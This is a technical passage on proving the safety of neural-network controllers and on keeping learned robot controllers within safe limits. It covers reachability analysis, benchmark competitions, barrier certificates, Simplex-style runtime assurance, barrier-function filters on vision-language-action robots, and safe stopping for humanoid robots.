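Another remedy is to bound each neuron with straight lines in *x* instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and the second neuron has matching bounds with −x in place of x. Subtracting the first neuron from the second puts *u* between −x − 0.5 and −x + 0.5. Because these bounds still depend on *x*, the *x* terms partly cancel in the next step, and x_next lies between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25.

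| Method | Range of x_next, in metres |
|---|---|
| Intervals, one box | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Intervals, split at zero | −1 to 1 |
| Straight lines, one box | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Straight lines, split at zero | −0.5 to 0.5 (exact) |

The strongest tools for checking a network separately from the system it controls bound the network's behavior with linear functions and split the problem into smaller pieces, processing thousands of them in parallel on graphics processors.

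### Why the sets grow

Each step starts from the oversized set that the last one produced, so the errors build up. With plain intervals and no splitting, the range for the lane example grows by half at every step. After ten steps it extends 58 metres to each side of the centre, although the real car is within a millimetre of it.

The shape of the set causes further growth. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step, and the software encloses it in an upright box each time. Each box is 1.41 times as wide as the last, so after one full turn the box is 16 times as wide as the square, which hasn't grown. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. Some tools avoid much of it by using more flexible shapes than boxes, but the shapes that suit the plant's equations often don't suit the network. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network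 Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, point out that converting between the two loses information in every control cycle, and that the accumulated error quickly makes the result useless.

Splitting reduces both kinds of growth, but the number of boxes multiplies with each state variable that is split. Halving the range of all 12 state variables of a small drone gives 2^12, or 4,096, boxes.

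### Cruise control and eleven other problems

A yearly competition shows the method's limits. In the 2026 round, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmark problems on the same server (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

One of the problems is adaptive cruise control. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and runs ten times a second. It receives the car's speed, the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, the speed the driver has set and the desired time gap, and it outputs an acceleration. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at about 32 m/s, and the following car travels at about 30 m/s (108 km/h). Then the lead car brakes at 2 m/s². The tools had to show that for the next 5 seconds the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 metres at its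 starting speed.

All four tools proved it. Immrax needed 0.1 seconds, JuliaReach 0.5, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2.

That proof covers 50 consecutive decisions by a neural network, but this is a small part of the task. After 5 seconds the lead car is still doing about 23 metres per second and would need roughly another 11 seconds to stop, and the proof does not exclude a crash in that time. The proof also covers a range of only 0.2 metres per second in each car's starting speed. This limitation is less serious than it looks, because covering every pair of speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second would take 22,500 such proofs, or about three hours at JuliaReach's pace, if all were equally easy.

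The table gives the results for all 12 problems.

| Problem | Seconds covered | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 | Safe (4 tools) | 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | 5 or 20 | All meet the requirement (3 tools) | 0.04 to 66 s |
| Simple car driving to a target | 10 | Reaches it (3 tools) | 7 to 11 s |
| Single pendulum | 1 | Meets the requirement (3 tools) | 0.6 to 4 s |
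| Turning a rigid body | 3 | Safe (3 tools) | 3 to 7 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 5 | Reaches it (2 tools) | 33 s and 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, two controllers | 6 | Both safe (2 tools) | 2 to 412 s |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 0.4 or 1 | One safe (2 tools), one unsafe | 0.4 s to 14 min |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 10 | Safe or unsafe, depending on the starting climb rate | under 1 s |
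| Aeroplane | 2 | Unsafe (3 tools) | 2 to 7 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 | Proved only for a smaller starting box (1 tool) | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | Unsolved | |

The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the longest successful proof covers 20 seconds of operation. In the docking problem, CORA's reachable set grew explosively even though simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety requirement, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. JuliaReach could prove that the limit was met after the range of starting speeds was halved. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach had to shrink the starting range to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

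A network's training greatly affects how easy it is to verify. For the obstacle-avoiding robot, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. A team that wants to prove something about its controller should therefore plan for verification before training.

Small differences in the model of the system can also change whether a controller passes verification. Three tools proved that the single-pendulum controller meets its requirement, while immrax found a violation for the same network and pendulum. Immrax modeled the network as acting continuously, whereas the other tools modeled it as updating its command every 0.05 seconds. Both results are right for the version they analyzed, so an engineer has to know which version describes the real machine.

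The 2025 round had five tools and the same 12 problems (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The tools that returned in 2026 proved essentially the same things, in some cases much faster. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

A newer method, presented in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), does better on some of these problems by analysing the network and the plant in one calculation. It applies linear bounds to both, carries the relationships from one time step to the next, and splits wherever the bounds are loosest, including partway through the time period. The paper's program, CLIPPER, solved 10 of 12 instances from the 2025 set, while CORA, the best existing tool in the comparison, solved eight. CLIPPER still failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. It also treats time as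 a series of separate instants, so its proofs do not cover what happens between them.

### Why larger networks are harder

A ReLU neuron, which computes max(0, ·), is either off (it outputs 0) or on (it passes its input through unchanged). Once we know which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But the cruise controller's 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations (about 10³⁰). Good bounds rule out most of them at once, as splitting at zero did in the lane example.

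Network verification is NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues note. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but nobody knows whether there is a method that always finds counterexamples quickly. Such a method would also give a quick way to solve every other problem in the class NP. NP-completeness does not prove that verification time must grow exponentially with the size of the network, and it describes only the worst case. A network can be much easier to verify when its developers train it with verification in mind, as the navigation robot shows.

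### Hours and years in space

The duration of the motion analysed is a poor measure of difficulty, because some machines move much more predictably than others. Evans and Armellin analysed a network with five layers of 32 neurons that steers a spacecraft to a meeting point over up to four hours. They describe the closed loop's motion with polynomials in the starting position, then bound them with interval arithmetic. Where a polynomial's estimated error is too large, the software halves the box of starting positions. With the fourth-order polynomials they used, each halving cuts the error bound by a factor of 32.

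The starting positions filled an area of 110 by 300 metres. The spacecraft passed if it came close enough to the target, as measured by a combined score based on a position error of 5 metres and a speed error of 0.01 metres per second. The software divided the area into 35 pieces and found 30 of them acceptable, covering 92.2% of the area. The other five lay at the edges, so an operator could avoid starting there. Evans and Armellin also applied the method to a flight of about 1,114 days from Earth to Mars, which required 478 pieces.

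These results are slightly weaker than proofs. The polynomials leave out small higher-order terms, and the method estimates their size by extrapolating from the terms it has calculated. This estimate is reasonable when the terms shrink steadily, but it isn't a guaranteed bound. The method also needs a smooth network, so the network here uses sine functions instead of max(0, ·).

### Proofs without a time limit

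A cruise controller should be safe on a trip of any length. One way to prove this is to find a boundary that the system can never cross. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0 now, then B(x_next) ≤ 0 after one step of the closed loop.

A system that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs. In continuous time, a common version of the third condition requires B to be decreasing wherever B = 0.

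For the lane example, B(x) = x² − 1 works. It is at most 0 for every start within 1 metre of the centre and positive beyond 1.2 metres. Since x_next = 0.5x, the next value of B is 0.25x² − 1, which is negative whenever x is within 1 metre. This proves that x stays within 1 metre at every future step, whereas step-by-step reachability analysis covers only the steps computed.

It is hard to find B for a realistic machine and then check the third condition with a neural network inside the loop. Researchers often train a second network to act as B, which leaves two networks to check. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, report that earlier continuous-time verification had handled only controllers with a single linear layer, and that comparable proofs without a time limit had handled at most about 30 neurons.

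### VerSAILLE

Teuber and colleagues propose VerSAILLE, a method that reuses proofs control engineers already have instead of searching for a new certificate. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them. The engineers write the rule and the plant's equations in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with continuous motion. They then use a program called KeYmaera X to prove that any controller that obeys the rule is safe forever.

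Cruise control again makes a good example. Suppose the gap is *d*, the following car is closing at speed *v*, it can brake at rate *b*, and it makes a decision every *T* seconds. A simplified envelope would be:

- Full braking is always permitted.
- Holding the present speed is permitted only if d − v·T > v²/(2b).

The second rule lets the car hold its speed only if it could still stop in time after one more interval without braking. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the gap must be more than 16.5 metres. A car that obeys these rules always keeps the gap d greater than the stopping distance v²/(2b), so it can always stop in time. A condition like this, which stays true at every step, is called an invariant.

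VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a check on the network alone, which looks for any state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network chooses a forbidden action. If a sound checker finds no such state, a theorem by Teuber and colleagues guarantees that the closed loop with that network is safe for unlimited time. The software doesn't have to propagate sets of states through the plant's equations, so no error builds up from step to step.

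However, most network checkers accept only linear conditions, and v² is not linear. A second method, Mosaic, approximates the curved boundaries with straight pieces, passes those to an existing checker, and tests each apparent violation against the exact formula. For cruise control, the software took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove safety or list all the violations, depending on the network and the approximation.

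The proof by Teuber and colleagues covers unlimited time, but it is weaker than the 5-second proof in one respect. In their cruise-control model the car ahead never changes speed, while the lead car in the competition brakes.

Their largest test was on networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons and chooses from up to nine instructions, such as "do not climb". The previous instruction determines which network is used. The networks had to keep the aircraft from ever coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another aircraft in level flight. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and each check took about 20 minutes. The other six failed, and the software mapped between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations for each. In one violation, the network tells the pilot to climb and then reverses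 the instruction, which leads to a near-collision 6 seconds later. Even the two networks that passed had violations when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe over large parts of its input range, because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts. They found the problem only through verification.

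The method needs a proved envelope, which exists for well-studied tasks such as braking and collision avoidance but not for most of what robots do. Where one exists, the same formula can also run on board as a safety filter that blocks forbidden commands.

### What every proof assumes

A proof applies to a mathematical model, so someone also has to show that the model describes the real machine. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state the rule that a property proved for the model also holds for the real machine if the assumptions hold for that machine and its surroundings. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. The papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and rarely stated assumptions about the neural network explicitly.

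Every proof described so far depends on a correct model of the plant. If a wet road reduces braking from 7.5 to 4 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 28 metres to stop instead of 15, and an envelope based on the dry figure permits actions that end in a crash. Some of the competition's models don't represent a particular machine. In the aeroplane model, for example, mass and gravity are both set to 1. That is fine for comparing software, but the results can't support a claim about any real aircraft.

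The proofs also assume limits on disturbances such as wind, and accurate measurements of the state. The lane example shows how much room such assumptions may leave. Suppose the sensor's reading is wrong by *e* metres and a gust moves the car *w* metres during each step. Then:

x_next = 0.5x − 0.5e + w

A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre stays within 1 metre as long as 0.5·|e| + |w| is at most 0.5, where e is the sensor error and w is the distance gusts move the car, both in metres. If gusts can move the car by 0.3 metres, the sensor error must be at most 0.4 metres. An engineer can check limits like these by measuring the wind and the sensor error, which makes them far more useful than an assumption that the sensor is "accurate". In an assurance case, each limit belongs in its own assumption oval or, better, in a claim supported by test results. If a limit holds only most of the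 time, a probabilistic contract can account for that probability in the conclusion.

### When the input is a camera image

The assumption about measurements is hardest to defend when the controller works from a camera. An equation can describe how a gap shrinks, but not what image a camera will record at 30 metres, because the image also depends on the light, the weather and everything else in view. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, while the cruise controller has only five inputs. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a study of networks that locate key points in images, notes that few verification studies handle camera images directly.

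The main way round this is to replace the camera with a second neural network that generates an image for any given state. The software can then compute bounds for both networks together. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the idea to emergency braking, with images from a driving simulator. One network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from each image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. The starting states cover distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 10,000 cells.

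| Images | Verifier | Safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The high number of unsafe cells is weak evidence against the controller. At 30 metres per second the car needs about 57 metres to stop under full braking, and under the benchmark's equations, a collision is unavoidable from about 32% of the starting states. In the greyscale test, 35% of the cells were unsafe, so a fault in the controller can explain only a few of them. All but three of the unresolved colour cells were still waiting for analysis.

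This is substantial progress, since nobody had reported results for the colour version before. The guarantee, however, applies to the image generator and not to the camera. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely the generated images match simulated ones, but have no proof of how far the two can differ and have not yet used images from a real camera. The generator's inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions that an engineer can compare with the operating domain.

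The type of network also affects how hard it is to verify. Vision-language-action models rely heavily on attention, which weighs each part of the input against the others, and tight bounds for attention are still an open problem. In 10 GPU-hours, the new method verified 120 cells with a conventional image network of 98,000 parameters, 55 with an attention network of about the same size, and 10 with an attention network of 1.73 million parameters. The largest network was also the most accurate, with less than half the distance error of the others, so a team that chose the easiest network to verify would get a car that judges distance less well.

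OpenVLA has about 4,000 times as many parameters as that largest network, and size is only one obstacle. A proof about a robot that washes cups would also need equations for how a wet cup slips in a gripper, a generator for every kitchen the robot might see, and a precise definition of an unsafe state. The methods described here cannot provide such a proof for the whole robot, but they can support narrower claims about the simpler parts around the model, such as a speed limit on the arm.

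### Proofs written by AI

Writing the proof of a control envelope has traditionally required an expert, which limits how many envelopes exist. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write these proofs. The model analyses the problem, then suggests a series of proof steps, which KeYmaera X checks. If the proof fails, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again.

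The system was tested on five problems that KeYmaera X could not solve automatically, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. GPT-5 found proofs for all five, each within eight runs and a budget of $24. The cooling problem had taken a human expert three days. A version that received a full list of its earlier attempts instead of summaries solved only two. In a harder test, the system had to work out the envelope as well as prove it, and it succeeded on four of the five.

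KeYmaera X checks every step, so a mistake by GPT-5 wastes time but does not produce a false proof. Other researchers are building similar checks around Lean, a proof checker that mathematicians use. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) introduces a library of safety certificates, each with a theorem that states exactly when the certificate guarantees safety. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates, and Lean and automatic solvers verify them.

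The five problems that Kabra and colleagues chose contain no neural networks. The controllers are explicit rules with symbols in place of numbers, so one proof can cover a train of any weight. But VerSAILLE starts from such a proof. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, and if stronger ones make envelopes easy to produce, engineers could apply VerSAILLE to many more machines, as long as the network is small enough to check and its inputs are measured quantities such as distance and speed.

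## How can a simpler system keep a learned controller within safe limits?

When a learned controller is too large to verify, engineers can put a simpler system between it and the motors and verify that system instead. The simpler system checks each command and overrides any that would take the machine outside its safe limits. Engineers call this runtime assurance because the checking happens while the machine runs.

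### The Simplex design

One well-known version, Simplex, dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted a safe way to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, apply it to neural networks. It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller, here a learned one, runs the machine most of the time. Nobody has to trust it.
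- A safe controller acts as the backup. It is simple enough to analyse fully, and may do no more than bring the machine to a halt.
- A safety monitor decides when to switch from one to the other.

The switching rule is the hard part, because the monitor has to act while the backup can still recover. For the car in the previous section, the backup would be full braking, and the monitor would have to start it when the gap fell to 16.5 metres. If the monitor waited until 14 metres, the car would crash even with perfectly working brakes, because it needs more than that distance to stop.

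Nesti and colleagues tried two kinds of rule for deciding when to switch to the backup. They tested the first on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright by swinging its base in a circle. The pendulum's equations are known, so they could look for a function V of the state, similar to energy, that always shrinks when the backup is in control. The backup can then restore balance from any state with V below a certain limit, and the monitor switches before V reaches that limit. They tested the second on a small rover. It is hard to write equations that cover everything a rover might meet, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. Such limits are easier to set up but depend more on the designers' judgement.

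The backup must also keep working when the network's software fails. Neural networks usually run on Linux with large software libraries, which can delay a command unpredictably or expose the system to attack. Nesti and colleagues therefore divided one chip into two isolated parts. The network runs in one, while the other contains the monitor, the backup and the connections to the sensors and motors. If the network freezes, the monitor can still stop the rover.

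### What is left to prove

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, explain the benefit for an aircraft flown by a neural network. Without runtime assurance, the safety argument has this form:

controller properties + vehicle properties → the aircraft is safe

With it, the form becomes:

simpler controller properties + filter properties + simpler vehicle properties → the aircraft is safe

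With the filter in place, engineers have to show that every command passes through it and that it releases only safe ones, rather than that the network chooses well in every state. This is much easier, but it still takes a lot of evidence. Rowanhill and colleagues list a reviewed model of how the aircraft moves, limits on disturbances such as wind, known delays, a checked derivation of the filter's formulas, and simulations of unusual cases.

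The argument also covers only the hazards written into the filter. A filter that keeps an aircraft away from other aircraft does not stop the network from using up all the fuel. For this reason, Rowanhill and colleagues conclude that the filter only partly satisfies the US military's requirement to show that software does not contribute to hazards.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

Simplex replaces the learned controller's command entirely, whereas a safety filter can change the command by the smallest amount that makes it safe. Such filters usually use a control barrier function, which resembles the barrier certificates of the previous section but restricts the commands of any controller, so nobody has to analyse the network.

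Suppose a robot moves straight towards an obstacle at speed *v*. Let *d* be the distance between them and d_min the smallest distance allowed. The barrier function is the margin that remains:

h = d − d_min

The robot is safe as long as h is not negative. Since the robot is approaching, h shrinks at rate *v*. The filter requires that h never shrink faster than α·h, where α is a constant that the designer chooses:

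v ≤ α·h

With α = 1 per second, a distance of 1.5 metres and a minimum of 0.5 metres, the margin h is 1 metre and the speed limit is 1.0 m/s. If the learned controller commands 1.4 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1.0 m/s. The limit falls as the robot gets closer. Even if the controller keeps commanding full speed, the margin shrinks as e^(−t), so the robot is 0.87 metres away after one second, 0.55 metres away after three, and in theory never reaches 0.5 metres.

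α must be low enough for the robot's brakes. The higher α is, the closer the robot can get before it has to slow down, but the harder it must then brake. A robot that follows the limit exactly must decelerate at α·v. At 1.4 m/s, that is 1.4 m/s² for α = 1 and 14 m/s² for α = 10, which is more than the acceleration due to gravity.

In three dimensions, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, write it as:

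minimise ‖u − u_requested‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here *u* is the command sent to the robot, and α(h) is 10h in their experiments. If the controller outputs 1.4 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter from the earlier example reduces the approach speed to 1.0 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot can still go around the obstacle.

Delays between checks and moving obstacles both cause trouble in practice. A computer holds each command for a short time *T*, during which the margin can shrink by α·h·T. With α = 10 and a check every 0.05 seconds, the robot uses up at most half its margin per step. If the filter checked only once per half-second batch of movements, the robot could travel five times the margin before the next check. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, the speed limit becomes v ≤ α·h − 1.2. In the example, this is −0.2 m/s, so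 the robot has to back away.

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions instead of a continuous range, like the collision-avoidance networks that tell a pilot to climb or not to descend. The filter for such a controller is called a shield, and engineers compute it in advance from a model with a finite number of states. They delete every unsafe state, then every state in which each available action could lead to a deleted one, and repeat the second step until no more states can be deleted. For example, suppose a cart moves 0 to 3 squares per step and can change its speed by only one square per step. If it is moving at speed 3 with two free squares before a wall, it can slow to 2 and stay clear of the wall for one step, but on the next it must move at least one square and will hit the wall. The shield therefore blocks any action that would bring the cart into that state. As with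 reachability analysis, each added variable multiplies the number of states, so shields suit small models.

### Keeping robots and people apart

Factories have used a simpler form of the same idea for years. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance between a person and a robot, and the robot slows or stops before the distance gets too short. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) gives the minimum distance as:

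S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table shows the calculation for an arm that moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and takes 0.3 seconds to brake. It uses 1.6 m/s for the person's speed, which is the value the specification prescribes when that speed isn't measured. The other values are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
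| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far someone can reach into the zone before the sensor detects them | 0.85 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's position | 0.02 m |
| S_p | Minimum distance | 1.86 m |

In the earlier example, the filter allowed 1.0 m/s at a distance of 1.5 metres, where this rule would already have stopped the robot. The filter's minimum distance of 0.5 metres would have to include allowances like these before the filter could protect a person.

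The formula also shows why the stop should not depend on the vision-language-action model. If the robot waited for the model to plan again, and its reaction time rose from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds as a result, the minimum distance would grow by more than a metre, to 2.90 metres.

Slowing the arm reduces the distance it needs only partly, because the allowances for reach and measurement error do not shrink. At a quarter of the speed, with equally strong brakes, it still needs 1.28 metres. Nobody can hand a tool to a robot that stops whenever a person comes that close. Quartz (2026) reports that freezing or slowing a robot whenever someone is near reduces productivity and makes tasks such as passing tools or sharing a load essentially impossible. The specification also offers a mode that allows contact if the force and pressure stay below set limits, but this restricts the robot's speed and weight.

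### Filters on vision-language-action robots

Since late 2025, several groups have put barrier-function filters on robots driven by vision-language-action models and measured collisions and the effect on task performance. Most used SafeLIBERO, a simulated test that Hu and colleagues built by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tabletop tasks. It has 32 scenes, each run 50 times. The vision-language-action model is usually π0.5, a successor to π0.

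AEGIS, a filter designed by Hu and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to identify the object most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras give its position, and the software wraps it in an ellipsoid. The barrier function then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the gripper, away from the first.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends this to five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks the obstacle as it moves. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) guards the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Its software maps all the occupied space rather than naming one obstacle, and computes a function that is zero on every surface and positive in the space between surfaces.

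| Filter and test | Runs with a collision, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, tested by Hu and colleagues | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| AEGIS, retested by Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9% → 27.0% | 49.1% → 68.1% |
| VLPSA, tested by Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal's filter, six kinds of obstacle motion | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

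The collision rates are high partly because the designers deliberately put obstacles in the way, and because SafeLIBERO counts a collision whenever an obstacle moves more than a millimetre. Wilkinson and colleagues counted collisions slightly differently. When Agarwal counted only runs in which the robot touched the obstacle, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. Even the best result in the table has a collision in about one run in 11, so none of these filters could serve as a factory's protective stop.

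A filter can raise the share of tasks a robot completes. Hu and colleagues explain that without one, the robot often knocks over an obstacle, which then blocks the object it was supposed to pick up.

The way the robot fails changes, which the totals don't show. Converting Agarwal's rates for stationary obstacles back into numbers of runs makes the change clear. In these runs, the filter guards all five parts of the arm and uses the obstacle's initial position throughout.

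| Outcome of 1,600 runs | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no collision | 241 | 846 |
| Completed, with a collision | 719 | 140 |
| Not completed, no collision | 24 | 351 |
| Not completed, with a collision | 616 | 263 |

The robot completed 986 tasks, about as many as the 960 before, but far more of them safely. In another 351 runs, it avoided the obstacle but never finished the task, which had not happened before. In a factory, someone would have to step in after each of these runs, which could bring people closer to the robot more often.

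Agarwal also ran a real arm 16 times with the filter and 16 without, while someone carried an obstacle across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 runs with the filter and 11 without. If the filter had no effect, a gap that large would occur in only about one in 90 such experiments. The robot completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few runs.

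### Why collisions remain

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the software identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids representing the gripper and the obstacle fully enclose them. In their tests, the robot still collided in 31% of runs. They attribute the collisions mostly to perception errors, such as choosing the wrong object or underestimating its size, and note that the rest of the arm had no protection.

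The barrier function in AEGIS is a single constraint that takes about a third of a millisecond to solve, but it depends on a vision-language model and an object detector, and nobody has verified either of them. This weakens the claim that only a small component needs to be proved safe. In 6 of 624 runs in Agarwal's tests, a wrong description from the vision-language model made the filter guard the wrong object. These failures barely affect the average, but in those runs the filter gave no protection against the real hazard.

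*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) also suggests that perception limits how well learned filters work. It compares filters that receive the true positions of objects with filters that work from camera images, on 50 scenes per task. The robots with true positions completed more tasks and collided as often or less often. With camera images, collision rates stayed high on two of the tasks.

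Better sensors would prevent only some of the remaining collisions. In one of Agarwal's tests, where the obstacle moved 30 centimetres and then stopped, the robot collided in 46.0% of runs without a filter and 22.4% with one. When the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and motion, the rate was still 18.4%. The filter's model of the robot and the world has faults that better sensing would not fix: it doesn't guard the elbow or upper arm, only approximates how the joints move, and has no term for the obstacle's speed.

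VLPSA accounts for moving obstacles. In one continuous trial, it kept a real arm clear of a person and a ball that repeatedly entered the workspace. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge a limit on how fast an obstacle may move, because the map takes time to update and the arm's retreat speed is limited. The filter also cannot protect something that no sensor has seen, or an object that slips in the gripper.

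One option is to use sensors that have their own safety certification. Begg (2026) reports on one from June 2026 in *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*. Many of the laser scanners that factories use for protective stops scan only a flat plane, so they can miss someone who leans in above it. A certified sensor that covers a volume would help close that gap. It would measure distance reliably but wouldn't identify the object. This suggests using certified sensors and a simple distance rule to protect people, and a camera-based filter to protect the glassware.

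### Blocking too much

A filter that treats every object as an obstacle would prevent the robot from picking anything up. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) leaves the object to be grasped off its list of obstacles, using the robot model's own attention (the parts of the image the model weighs most heavily). This takes little computation, but it makes the filter depend on the model it is supposed to check, so one mistake can affect both.

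On the real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues use an object detector to find the target and erase it from the map of occupied space. If the detector drew its box around a hand, the filter would stop protecting the hand.

Strict filtering can reduce the number of tasks a robot completes. On the tasks that vary which object the robot must pick up, VLPSA cut the completion rate from 49.5% to 39.0%, although the share completed without a collision nearly doubled. Some tasks failed because the robot kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Across all tasks, VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed 55.5% of tasks, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS. The two completed about the same share safely. AEGIS may well be the better choice if the obstacle is a milk carton, but not if it could be a person's arm, because the extra collisions would then matter far more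 than the unfinished tasks.

A filter can also push the robot into situations that its model has not learned to handle. Hu and colleagues saw the arm rise over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the training data, then behave erratically and fail to return. AEGIS reduced the completion rate on long tasks from 54.3% to 46.3%. When Wilkinson and colleagues retested AEGIS, it increased the rate from 39.5% to 45.0%, so the loss may depend on details of the test.

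Filtering can also make tasks take longer. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a method that applies the safety constraint while the model is generating its movements. Across the eight scenes of one task group, the method avoided collisions in 84% of runs, against 75% for AEGIS, and completed 86% of tasks, against 80%. But the average run took 306 steps instead of 201. The unfiltered robot's runs seem to have ended at 300 steps, so the new method probably had a longer time limit, which may explain some of its extra successes.

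### When stopping is dangerous

Runtime assurance needs something safe to fall back on. For an arm bolted to a table, this is usually a stop, since brakes can hold the joints in place. Agarwal's filter doesn't include even a stop. If no command satisfies all its constraints, the robot carries out the model's original command, even though this is when the filter is needed most. Agarwal acknowledges this and suggests adding a safe fallback.

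Cutting the power to a legged robot is itself a hazard. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) points out that an emergency shutdown is more complicated for a machine that needs active control to remain standing. If a robot 1.75 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (√(3gL), where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the robot's height). A limp robot would crumple and land differently, but it could still hurt anyone within reach of the fall. The separation formula does not account for a fall because it assumes that a stopped robot stays where it is.

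One remedy is to keep the motors powered until the machine has come to rest, which machinery engineers call a Category 1 stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the power at once. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit, a humanoid that moves goods in warehouses and factories, has a Category 1 stop and a separate safety controller that meets performance level d.

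A robot that stops while standing can still fall if the power then goes off, so it also has to get down. Pearl (2026) reports in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* that Agility's Digit 5, announced in September 2026, can avoid people, stop, or lower itself into a seated position, where it has much less height to fall from. The article gives no figures for how reliably Digit 5 does this. Agility's description of the system mentions "proprietary AI algorithms" for detecting people, which are harder to verify than a scanner and a distance rule.

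Controlled lowering also takes time. If the robot needs two seconds to sit down, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to start sitting down while the person is at least that far away, and in a busy warehouse it might spend much of the day sitting.

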